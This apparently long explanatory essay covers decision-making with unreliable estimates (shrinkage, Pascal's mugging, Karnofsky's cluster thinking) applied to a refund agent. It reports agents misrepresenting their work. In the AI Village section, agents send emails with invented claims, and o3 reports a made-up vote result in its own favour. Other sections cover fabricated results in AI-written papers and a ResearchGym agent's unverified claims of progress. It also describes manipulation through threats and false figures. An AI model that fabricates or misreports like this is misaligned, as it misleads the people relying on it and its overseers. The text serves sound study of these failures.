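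Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling each estimate toward a typical value, the more strongly the less reliable the estimate is. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

$$m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(x-m)$$

where $x$ is the original estimate, $e$ is its standard error, $m$ is the typical value of such options, and $s$ is the spread (standard deviation) of their true values. The fraction is the weight that the estimate deserves. The table shows two options when the typical value is 5 and the spread is 3.

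| Option | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.08 | 6.2 |

B looked twice as good as A, but after shrinkage A is clearly better. Even an unbiased estimate needs this adjustment, because its errors cancel out only over many estimates and the agent has just one. A rough, very high estimate is more likely to be a chance overestimate of an ordinary option than an accurate estimate of an extraordinary one.

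With many comparable options, the agent can work out $m$ and $s$ from the estimates themselves. Suppose the estimates average 5 and have a standard deviation of 5, and tests show that their standard error is 4. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so the true values have a variance of 25 − 16 = 9 and a standard deviation of 3. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both relied on it.

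In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then scored the instructions on 600 separate questions. When the fixed set had only 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

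With 16 questions, the winners' apparent advantages over the other versions were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought the average to within 0.6 points of the right figure. But over whole runs, none of the stricter rules for accepting a new version, including one based on shrinkage, reliably beat keeping whichever version scored best. Hu and Tang suggest that the current version may already be hard to replace because its own score was lucky.

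A builder who picks the best of several instructions for a refund agent should therefore retest the winner on claims that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single measurement of the gain was still typically off by about 6 points.

### Multiplying guesses

Suppose the refund agent suspects that a batch of headsets is faulty and wants to estimate how much profit the shop will lose. It multiplies five guesses: the number of headsets in the batch, the share that are faulty, the share of affected buyers who will stop using the shop, the number of orders each would have placed, and the profit per order. The answer is $10,000. Each guess is uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning that an error of one standard deviation makes it three times too high or too low.

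If the errors are independent, some will be high and others low, so they partly cancel. The product is then uncertain by a factor of

$$3^{\sqrt{5}}\approx 12$$

and the loss could easily be anywhere from about $860 to $117,000. If all five errors lean the same way, nothing cancels and the factor is $3^5=243$. The range is then $41 to $2.4 million.

Guesses from a single model will often err in the same direction. If the model starts by treating the customer's complaint as a sign of a serious defect, all five guesses may be too high. Asking for each number in a separate conversation should also help, although the model may have the same bias every time.

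Even independent errors can inflate an estimate on average when guesses are multiplied. If a guess is equally likely to be three times the true figure or a third of it, it averages about 1.67 times the true figure, the mean of 3 and 1/3. The product of five such guesses averages about 13 times the true figure.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, faced errors from both selection and multiplication. They used AI agents to improve the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, over eight rounds. In each round they tried new versions on real users for about two days and adopted the one that most increased the share of users who came back the next day, provided it beat the current version. Seven rounds produced a winner, and multiplying the measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%. But they had chosen each winner because its measured gain was high, so the measurements tended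 to overstate the true gains. After shrinkage to correct for this, the total was 13.2%, equivalent to about 1.8% for each of the seven rounds instead of 3.7%. The share of all users who returned rose by 13.7% over the same period, although other changes to the app may have contributed.

To make a product of several estimates more reliable, the agent should measure the most uncertain one. Suppose one estimate in the headset calculation is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other four by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 11.5. Looking up one of the four better-known numbers lowers this only to 11.1, while measuring the worst one lowers it to about 2.2. The shop can also check the final result against its records, such as the profit it lost after earlier faulty batches.

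### Working out the break-even probability first

Some decisions depend on tiny differences in probability. Suppose the agent can close accounts that look like duplicates. Closing a real duplicate saves the shop $1, but closing a genuine customer's account by mistake costs it $100. If $p$ is the probability that the account is a duplicate, the expected value of closing it is

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 100$$

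This is positive only if $p$ is above 100/101, or about 99.0%. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time gains the shop $0.495 per account, while one that is right 98% of the time loses it $1.02. The two probabilities differ by only 1.5 percentage points, but the second agent makes four times as many mistakes.

Telling these agents apart takes a lot of evidence. An agent that is right exactly 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 accounts in a row right, so the shop would need roughly 300 tests without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the agent is above the break-even probability. A model's statement that it is "99.5% confident" after reading one account is much weaker evidence than that.

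A builder can often avoid relying on a precise probability by calculating the break-even probability and checking whether the evidence shows that the true probability is above or below it. In the refund example, a review costs $14, so the break-even chance of a false claim is $14 divided by the item's price. Suppose the shop's records suggest that between 5% and 20% of claims are false, depending on the product. For a $40 cable, the break-even probability is 35%, so the agent should pay the refund. For a $2,000 laptop, it is 0.7%, so the agent should send the claim for review. The exact rate matters only for items priced between $70 and $280.

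The $14 rests partly on invented numbers. If a review could cost anything from $8 to $26, the uncertain range widens to $40 to $520. The agent can still settle claims outside that range without estimating anything. The $120 headset falls inside it, where opening the order history or collecting better records is most likely to be worthwhile.

The two options are worth almost the same only when the real probability is near the break-even point, so a wrong choice can matter even when the agent's estimate is near that point. Suppose the agent estimates 10%. If the real probability is 12%, paying for the headset immediately costs the shop an average of 40 cents more than a review, but if it is 20%, the difference is $10.

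### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

A very large payoff can make even a minute probability decisive. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, describes a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon and offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal instead. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about a similar case in 2007. In Bostrom's version, the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger has them and will keep a promise. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The expected value of the offer is

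$$10^{-16}\times 10^{18}=100\text{ happy days}$$

so Pascal hands over the wallet. A lower probability wouldn't have saved him, because the mugger hears the probability before naming the reward.

A customer could try the same thing on the refund agent by threatening to get the shop fined $10 billion unless it pays for the headset. If the agent gives the threat a one-in-a-million chance of coming true, the expected loss is $10,000, far more than $120. If the agent lowers the probability to one in a billion, the customer can raise the fine to $10 trillion.

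One way to avoid this is to bound utility, which means limiting how good or bad any outcome can be. If no outcome can be worth more than a billion happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-millionth of a day. An agent with bounded utility can still satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. But somebody has to choose the limit, and near it the agent gives little weight to differences that matter. If a shop sets the limit on losses at $1 million, its agent will treat a fire that destroys one warehouse as almost as bad as a fire that destroys ten.

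Another option is to discount very small probabilities, for example by treating anything below one in 100,000 as zero. This violates the independence axiom, because a one-in-a-million chance of a prize would be worth no more than the same chance of a disaster. It can also hide risks that add up. If each refund has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an agent that handles 10,000 claims a year will ignore the danger every time, even though the shop faces a 1% chance of disaster each year. Ordinary decisions can also depend on small probabilities, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of voting in an election.

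The agent could also start out more sceptical of bigger claims. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, shows how this could work in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally* (2011). Suppose experience suggests that the values of possible actions are centred on 0 with a spread of 1. This is the agent's prior, meaning what it believes before it hears the claim. Someone then claims that an action is worth $X$, but the estimate is so rough that its standard error is also $X$. Shrinkage reduces the value to

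$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}$$

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so Pascal has less reason to pay as the mugger promises more.

This result depends on the bell curve, which makes enormous values almost impossible from the start. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment that the bell curve is the wrong distribution for such cases. If very large values are rare, but less rare than the bell curve implies, the adjusted value needn't fall as the claim grows. A sceptical prior can also make an agent slow to act on a true warning. For example, if a customer reports that a headset could burn a house down, the possible harm is far outside the agent's usual experience, and the first evidence may be rough.

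Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, asks whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. In Russell's simplest model, half of all muggers have a $10^{-16}$ chance of being honest and half have a $10^{-20}$ chance, but Pascal can't tell which are which. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about $5\times10^{-17}$. Each mugger offers a reward worth 1.5 happy days by Pascal's guess. If he guesses $10^{-16}$, the offer is actually worth 0.75 days, and he should refuse. If he guesses $10^{-20}$, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, so the offer is actually worth about 7,500 days and he should accept. Pascal would therefore pay only the muggers who seem less honest. In Russell's more realistic models, allowing for mistakes can help Pascal resist larger offers, but a large enough offer will always persuade him.

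Every reply has awkward results, but the builder of a refund agent doesn't need to solve the general problem. The customer's threat works only if the agent takes the size of the fine from the customer's message. The builder would stop it by having the agent take figures for large losses only from the shop's own records or legal advice.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky was mainly concerned with more ordinary decisions. He objected to choosing charities with formulas whose inputs were mostly guesses, even if the guesses were as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but wildly guesses that $1,000 given to medical research would save two lives. Taken literally, the estimates favour letting the child drown. Choosing charities this way also gives them a reason to hide their results, because a charity with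 vague results and an impressive estimate will beat a well-studied one with a modest estimate.

He compares this to choosing a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. The same method would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

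Cutting every estimate by the same percentage doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, halving both estimates would give 5 for A and 10 for B, so B would still rank higher. The right adjustment depends on how rough each estimate is and how far it is from the typical value. Karnofsky thought people could rarely work this out formally for charities. He preferred relying on informed intuition and giving more weight to conclusions that several unrelated arguments supported.

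GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) builds on this preference by comparing two ways to decide. In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, puts in a best guess for each part and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person considers several perspectives separately and limits the influence of the uncertain ones, however large the numbers they produce. One of those perspectives can be an expected value calculation.

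Karnofsky's example of sequence thinking is economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson lists ten conditions that must all hold, each with a probability of 50–80%. If the probability of one is really one in 100,000, or if Hanson has overlooked a condition that unlikely, his estimate is too high by a factor of tens of thousands.

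Cautious adjustments may not help. Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches space colonization. A sequence thinker cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% twice, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which divides the space estimate by 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach when the benefits include all the people who might live in space. A cluster thinker would count the space estimate as one weak point in that charity's favour, then consider which organisation is better run and which kind of charity has the better track record.

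Another of Karnofsky's arguments applies especially well to an agent that invents numbers. A drunk person may come up with a convincing argument for jumping from a height. Adjusting the numbers in the argument won't make it safe, because the same impaired judgment would choose the adjustments. A fixed limit on how much such an argument can count is safer. Likewise, a model asked to discount its own invented numbers may just invent the discount too.

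Karnofsky still considers sequence thinking better than cluster thinking for generating new ideas and for discussion, because it shows people exactly where they disagree. He believes the world needs more of it. He advises using sequence thinking to investigate and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

### Replies to Karnofsky

In a comment on the 2011 essay, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, but pointed out that an adjusted estimate is still an expected value. Choosing the option with the highest expected value is fine if one calculates it correctly, and Karnofsky had shown only that the raw figures were incorrect. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is also to calculate more carefully and then pick the highest result.

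Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and later co-founded Anthropic, thought this reply missed the point. He accepted expected value as a goal, but argued that explicit calculations are usually misleading in practice because they are too hard to do well. He also warned that the language of expected value has "a dangerously seductive quality", because people tend to forget the caveats once they have written down numbers. Ord seems right that expected value is the standard for judging decisions. Whether explicit calculation is a misleading procedure, as Amodei argued, depends on the quality of the numbers, which varies between decisions.

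A harder problem for shrinkage is that the prior may be invented too. BeerAdvocate gives no formal reason for adding ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred, and its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. David Barry, another commenter, showed how much the choice of prior can matter for charities. He started with an estimate that a certain health programme saves a life for $100, and assumed that only 5% of charities running such programmes do that well. The typical cost then depends on how widely the charities' costs vary, which the raw estimate doesn't show. A typical charity saves a life for about $260 if the costs of the middle 95% differ by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

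A builder can at least check whether the choice of prior affects the decision. In the example with options A and B, A stays ahead unless the prior's spread is above about 7, rather than the 3 used there, or its typical value is above about 9, rather than 5. In the restaurant example, the popular restaurant wins even if the website adds just one imaginary review. If every reasonable prior leads to the same choice, it doesn't matter much that somebody made one up. If reasonable priors lead to different choices, shrinkage can't settle the decision, and the agent needs better evidence.

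Cluster thinking also requires arbitrary choices about which perspectives to include and how much weight each can have. Karnofsky admits that these weights are hard to explain or check. Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments can also suppress one that deserves attention. If four perspectives favour an ordinary refund and one weak report suggests a fire hazard, a simple vote would disregard the report.

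Judging without numbers still requires guessing. Karnofsky acknowledges that intuition dominates both kinds of thinking when uncertainty is high. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that informal judgments also involve uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimization. Someone who considers thirty charities and funds the one that feels best is likely to be disappointed for the same reason as someone who ranks thirty estimates and funds the top one.

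The shop's original $50 limit implies a guess of this kind. When a review costs $14, the limit minimizes the shop's losses only if about 28% of claims near $50 are false. The managers may never have thought of that number, and they may have had other reasons for choosing $50. But once someone writes down the 28% figure, staff can compare it with the claims they have investigated. If only 10% were false, the shop has been reviewing many claims that it should have paid without review.

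## What agents did with unreliable numbers

Researchers have observed language-model agents working with numbers that were wrong or made up. In the most direct test, an experiment with coding contracts, models estimated their own odds of success and then gained or lost by acting on those estimates. Less direct evaluations measure how wrong such estimates are, how models react to false figures in a prompt, or how often agents make figures up. None of them reports an agent that invented both the odds and the payoffs, calculated an expected value and acted on it.

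### Sensible choices based on bad odds

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut offered language models contracts to write short Python programs. A model earned $1 if its program passed every test and lost $1 if it didn't, so it should have accepted only when it was more likely than not to succeed. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier programs, results and profits still in the prompt.

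The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models could do and 193 that none of them could, with adjustments for two newer models. They ran all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, each either doable or impossible, so half the contracts were worth taking. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every one. A model that always predicted correctly whether it would succeed would average 50 cents per contract.

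Every model was overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates a little but became much more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of those it was offered. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Bigger models didn't always learn better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

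The models that learned got only slightly better at telling doable tasks from impossible ones. Most of their gain came from declining more contracts. At even odds, declining contracts at random gains nothing on average, so the models must already have had some ability to tell the tasks apart, which their high estimates had kept them from using.

Suppose a model is offered ten contracts, and each one it accepts earns $1 if it fulfils the contract and loses $1 if it doesn't. It estimates a 90% chance of fulfilling each of five contracts, and can fulfil four of them. It estimates a 70% chance for each of the other five, and can fulfil one. If it trusts its estimates, it accepts all ten and earns $5 − $5 = $0. If it learns from its failures to accept only contracts it rates at 80% or above, it accepts the first five and earns $4 − $1 = $3.

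Barkan and his co-authors also checked whether the choices made sense given the stated odds. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a cutoff above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. The best cutoffs matched nearly all the decisions. At a cutoff of $p_T$, a model with a profit of $w$ should find accepting and declining equally good:

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

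Here $u$ is the utility of a given profit. If a model that has earned nothing so far accepts a contract only when it estimates at least a 70% chance of success, it treats a \$1 loss as about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as a \$1 gain is good. All the models were cautious in this way, which partly made up for their overconfidence. This caution also explains why a small fall in a model's estimates could make it decline many more contracts.

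The evidence for rational choice is weaker than it looks. Any set of cutoffs between 0% and 100% produces a utility function in which more money is better, so finding such a function for every model adds nothing to the finding about cutoffs. Each model also gave its estimate and decision in the same one-line reply, which makes it easy for the two to agree. But Smolin and Wilder, who used separate prompts, also found that strong models mostly act on the probabilities they state.

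The experiment had other limits. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. GPT-4.1 failed to adjust even though the researchers had told the models to learn from contracts they had accepted and failed. The models also found out immediately whether each program worked, unlike a refund agent that pays a false claim.

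### Overconfidence in longer tasks

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and newer models. Three coding agents each tried to fix the same 100 problems in large programs. A second copy of each agent's model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the chance that the fix was right. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a successful fix got a higher estimate than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

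| Model | Problems solved | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work | Discrimination after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Nobody acted on these estimates, so the experiment doesn't test decisions. To see what acting on them would do, suppose a good fix is worth $100 to a company and a bad one costs it $100. Accepting a fix has an expected value of $54 at Gemini's average estimate of 77%, but at its real success rate of 22%, the company would lose an average of $56 per accepted fix.

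All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, even though they had more information afterward. With only 100 problems, that difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking fix makes the model more confident. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the agent would need to know an exact setting that it couldn't look up. The estimate rose to 82% after the model saw a fix, which turned out to be wrong.

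Asking the model to look for bugs before estimating gave the best calibration of any estimate made before or after the work. The calibration error, the average gap between the stated chances and the real success rates, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Looking for bugs raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the standard prompt led to an estimated 85% chance of success for a one-line fix that failed. When asked to look for bugs, the model found that another part of the program would still drop the new information, and it estimated 25%.

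For GPT, though, the bug search lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by about the same amount. A builder could get better calibration with less computation by correcting the standard estimates with a formula fitted to past results, which brought GPT's calibration error down to 0.01. But because the original estimates barely distinguished fixes that worked from fixes that didn't, the corrected ones would mostly be near 35%, which wouldn't help much in choosing which fixes a person should review. For Gemini and Claude, the search lowered the estimates for bad fixes more than for good ones, which would be more useful, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

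Two other ways to get a better estimate also didn't work well. When asked during the work, the models became less confident as they went on, and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its real success rate. GPT's calibration error was lower at that point than with the bug search. But confidence fell about as much on problems the agent went on to solve as on those it didn't, so a rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would also end attempts that would have succeeded. Asking several models didn't help either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

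### False figures in the prompt

An agent may also get a bad number from its surroundings, such as an out-of-date dashboard. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give a probability, search the web for information up to that day, or decline because nobody could know. There were 40 cases, and Aggarwal varied how much market data came with the question.

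| Data in the prompt | Models that gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

In a separate comparison with 24 cases, Aggarwal tested whether the data had to be true to make the models forecast more often. The models gave a forecast 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 36.8% with a panel on which every figure was false, and 24.5% in the comparison group. Aggarwal describes that group as having no panel, but according to the paper's methods it had a short one with the price, its recent change and two indicators. Adding data where there was none could therefore have a larger effect than this comparison suggests.

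The false figures were real figures for the same asset on another date, adjusted to be consistent with each other, so a model had no way to spot them and wasn't wrong to believe them. Its mistake was to treat the panel as a reason to forecast, when even accurate figures couldn't answer the question.

This is one study by a single independent researcher, and its averages combine models that behaved very differently. The three Claude models account for most of the effect. They gave a forecast 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% of the time with either full panel. Three other models nearly always gave a forecast, whatever they were shown. Four never did, although one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave answers that Aggarwal's software couldn't read.

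The forecasts were also mostly close to 50%. With the full panel in the 40-case test, only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. Telling a client that a price has a 53% chance of rising is hardly reckless, and some people would prefer it to a refusal. The forecast becomes dangerous if it is used with a rule such as "buy if the chance is above 50%", because 53% and 95% then lead to the same decision.

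The forecasts also contained no useful information. Their average squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%. This may overstate how bad the models are, since they agreed with each other about 90% of the time, mostly because they followed recent price trends. The 257 forecasts are therefore more like a few dozen independent guesses, and following trends might have worked in another period.

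The effect nearly disappeared when Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether anyone could know the answer. With the full panel, the share of forecasts fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. The instruction to decide first didn't stop the models from answering other questions, and they could read the panels. In a related test with questions that the data could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, they got 858 of 859 answers right.

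Aggarwal also trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model gave no forecasts on the original 40 market questions, but its behavior depended on the answer format. When the format left no room for reasoning, several versions of the model got only 46–78% of answerable questions right, compared with 89–99% when they could reason first. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, gave a forecast for all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather. The two formats differed in other ways, so the lack of reasoning may not be the whole explanation. Still, if software needs a bare number from an agent, its builder should probably let the agent write out its reasoning first.

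Aggarwal's experiment tests the decision to forecast rather than a choice based on a forecast, since nothing depended on the answer. The refund agent would take the same precaution by asking whether the order history could show that a headset claim is false before estimating how likely the claim is to be false.

### Made-up figures in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies each have a computer, an email account and a shared group chat, and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. The agents once built a website to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and emailed charities about it. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, declined to use it. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined the tool but also "validated" it.

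The claim became more exaggerated as the agents repeated it. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes later emails claiming that Heifer's staff were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, and that it had cut their screening time by 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 made similar claims even though it had recorded the rejection in its own notes. Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

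Claude Sonnet 3.7 also invented figures for how many people were playing a puzzle game the agents had made. Tekofsky found only a short explanation in its reasoning: "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". The agent was using the numbers to persuade someone, and there is no sign that it used them to decide what to do. But a charity that believed the 90% figure could have been misled in its own calculation of whether to adopt the tool.

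OpenAI's o3 came closer to acting on data it had made up. When it couldn't find the data it needed, it often wrote plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. While the agents were organising an event, o3 also began treating a nonexistent list of 93 contacts as real. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that o3 convinced every other agent that the list existed, and that they wasted more than eight hours on it. When viewers asked for the result of a vote on whether o3 should stay in charge, it reported a made-up result in its own favour. Sonnet 3.7 checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

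The way these agents store memories makes such mistakes more likely. After every 40 actions, an agent adds what it thinks is important to its notes, and it summarises the notes when they get too long. Kozobarich explains that a summary may keep a conclusion but lose the doubts about it. A refund agent could write "assume 10% of claims are false" on Monday and find "10% of claims are false" in its notes on Friday. The invented number then looks like recorded data, unless the agent has copied its source, or the words "no source", into every summary.

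Very few of these inventions came with a stated intention to deceive. A review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. That count understates how often agents invented things, and a monitor that looks only for stated intentions would miss most of the false claims in the emails.

The Village shows that these things can happen, but not how often. It had only one copy of each model, each with its own accumulated memories, and the agents influenced each other. Later models also did better. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2 had not made up resources the way o3 did.

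### Forecasts without a check

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents problems from five recent machine-learning papers, with each paper's proposed method removed. The agents had to come up with their own method and test it. Only one of 15 runs by the main agent, which was based on GPT-5, beat the best method the agent had been given.

In an additional run, the agent received a hint about the original solution to a problem in training simulated robots. The best method supplied with the problem scored 3,395. The agent wrote that "Returns should improve substantially", and its score was then close to zero. Later it wrote that results would improve as long jobs continued, but its final score was about one-fiftieth of the supplied method's. When it described its program as being in a "strong state", its average score was about 17. It made each of these statements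 just after changing the code or starting a job, before testing anything.

The agent's method was supposed to generate artificial practice data for the robots, but the count in the log was zero at every checkpoint. Reading that number would have taken almost no effort and, in terms of the value of computation, would have been worth far more than another hour of training.

In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 was waiting for a training job whose log had stopped changing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours, it checked the log at least six times and noticed that the time and file size were the same. It decided that the computer was probably delaying the output, when in fact the job had crashed.

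These cases are only indirect evidence about expected value. The forecasts were in words, so nobody can score them as probabilities. All three came from one run, although Garikaparthi and colleagues saw milder overconfidence in many other runs. The transcripts also can't show whether the agent would have chosen differently with a more accurate forecast.

### Results that nobody measured

Made-up figures can also end up in finished reports. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 reports in which nearly 20% of the errors came from invented content. One system wrote that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, a figure that isn't public. Over that period, $1,000 would grow to about $196,000 at the invented rate, compared with about $6,700 at 10% a year. An investor who relied on the invented rate could make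 a very bad decision.

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 results in 144 scientific papers written mainly or entirely by AI. The agent compared the results with the programs that were supposed to have produced them, running the programs where necessary. It confirmed half of the results, could not verify 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

"Fabricated" here covers any conflict between a paper and its code or results, including some honest programming mistakes. The most common cause was a fixed or simulated value in the code where the paper described an experiment. One paper reported that an AI method had a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5%, but the code set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise, so nobody had measured the result or its margin of error. Such cases, together with fake data used in place of real data, make up about 8% of all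 the results that Chen and colleagues checked. That is a better estimate of how many results were invented, though it relies on a language model to sort the causes.

Human experts agreed with the coding agent on 142 of the 144 fabrications it reported in a sample of 30 papers. They didn't search for fabrications it had missed, so the real rate could be higher. The rate varied greatly between systems. It was over 50% for MLR-Agent, from 2025, and 0.4% for FARS, from 2026, perhaps because FARS used better models and divided the work between several agents.

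This study suggests that a second agent may not notice an invented result, though it doesn't test what an agent does with one. AI reviewers had already examined the papers from a scientific conference, but they raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications that the coding agent found in them, because they mostly looked for contradictions in the text and rarely compared it with the code. A shop that asks a second model to review its refund agent's calculations should therefore give that model the order records and the investigated claims as well as the agent's explanation.

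## Limiting what an agent may do on its own estimates

A reviewer with access to the records will catch some invented numbers but not all of them, so a builder also has to decide how much the agent may do based on an estimate that could be wrong. One bad estimate at one refund desk usually just leads to a worse decision. Bad estimates become a safety problem because copies of a model share its errors, an agent trained to finish tasks also estimates the probabilities used to decide whether it may continue, outsiders can influence its estimates, and some losses are permanent.

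### How a bad estimate becomes dangerous

Imagine 100 clerks who each estimate what share of refund claims are false, and who are each typically off by 5 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically off by only 0.5 points. Now replace the clerks with 100 copies of one model, and assume that half of the variance in their errors comes from a bias they all share. The typical error of the average is then

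$$5\times\sqrt{0.5+\frac{0.5}{100}}\approx 3.6\text{ points}$$

and no number of extra copies can bring it below 3.5. Mixing models from different companies may not help much either, since the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly made the same wrong predictions.

A shared bias also changes how losses are spread over time. Suppose 1,000 shops each face a 1% chance per year that their agent makes a ruinous mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about ten shops fail each year. If they all come from one flaw in one model, then in 99 years out of 100 no shop fails, and in the other year all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is the same, and each shop's own risk is 1% either way, so no shop would notice the difference in its own calculation.

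Pressure to finish a task can bias an agent's estimates even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose the shop tells its agent to clear the queue by five o'clock, and a claim is cleared if the agent pays it but stays open if the agent hands it over. The agent may pay for a $120 headset if its own estimate of the chance that the claim is false is below 11.7%. If the right figure is 13% and the agent's estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single estimate will be low enough about a quarter of the time. But if the agent recalculates whenever the answer is to hand the claim over, the chance of getting a low enough estimate within five tries is more than three quarters. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as they worked on a task, though the experiment couldn't show whether pressure to finish was the cause.

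Anyone who can show the agent a number can influence what it does. Pascal's mugger is the extreme case, and the false market panels in Aggarwal's experiment were a milder one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, offers a partial defence. It gives every instruction a level of authority, and a message with less authority should not affect how the model interprets a rule with more. OpenAI also wants its models to resist arguments such as "if you don't do this, 1000s of people will die". But a false figure can also come in a passing remark. A refund agent could ignore a customer's demand for money and still believe the customer's remark that half of these headsets arrive broken.

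Permanent losses cause a different problem, because a simple calculation leaves out the value of waiting. Say the agent can delete some old claim photographs, which would save the shop $100 in storage. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will ask for them next month, and not having them would cost $800. Deleting them now is worth 100 − 0.10 × 800 = $20, and keeping them for good is worth $0, so the agent deletes them. But the shop could also wait a month, at a cost of $10, and delete them if no auditor has asked. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10 = $80.

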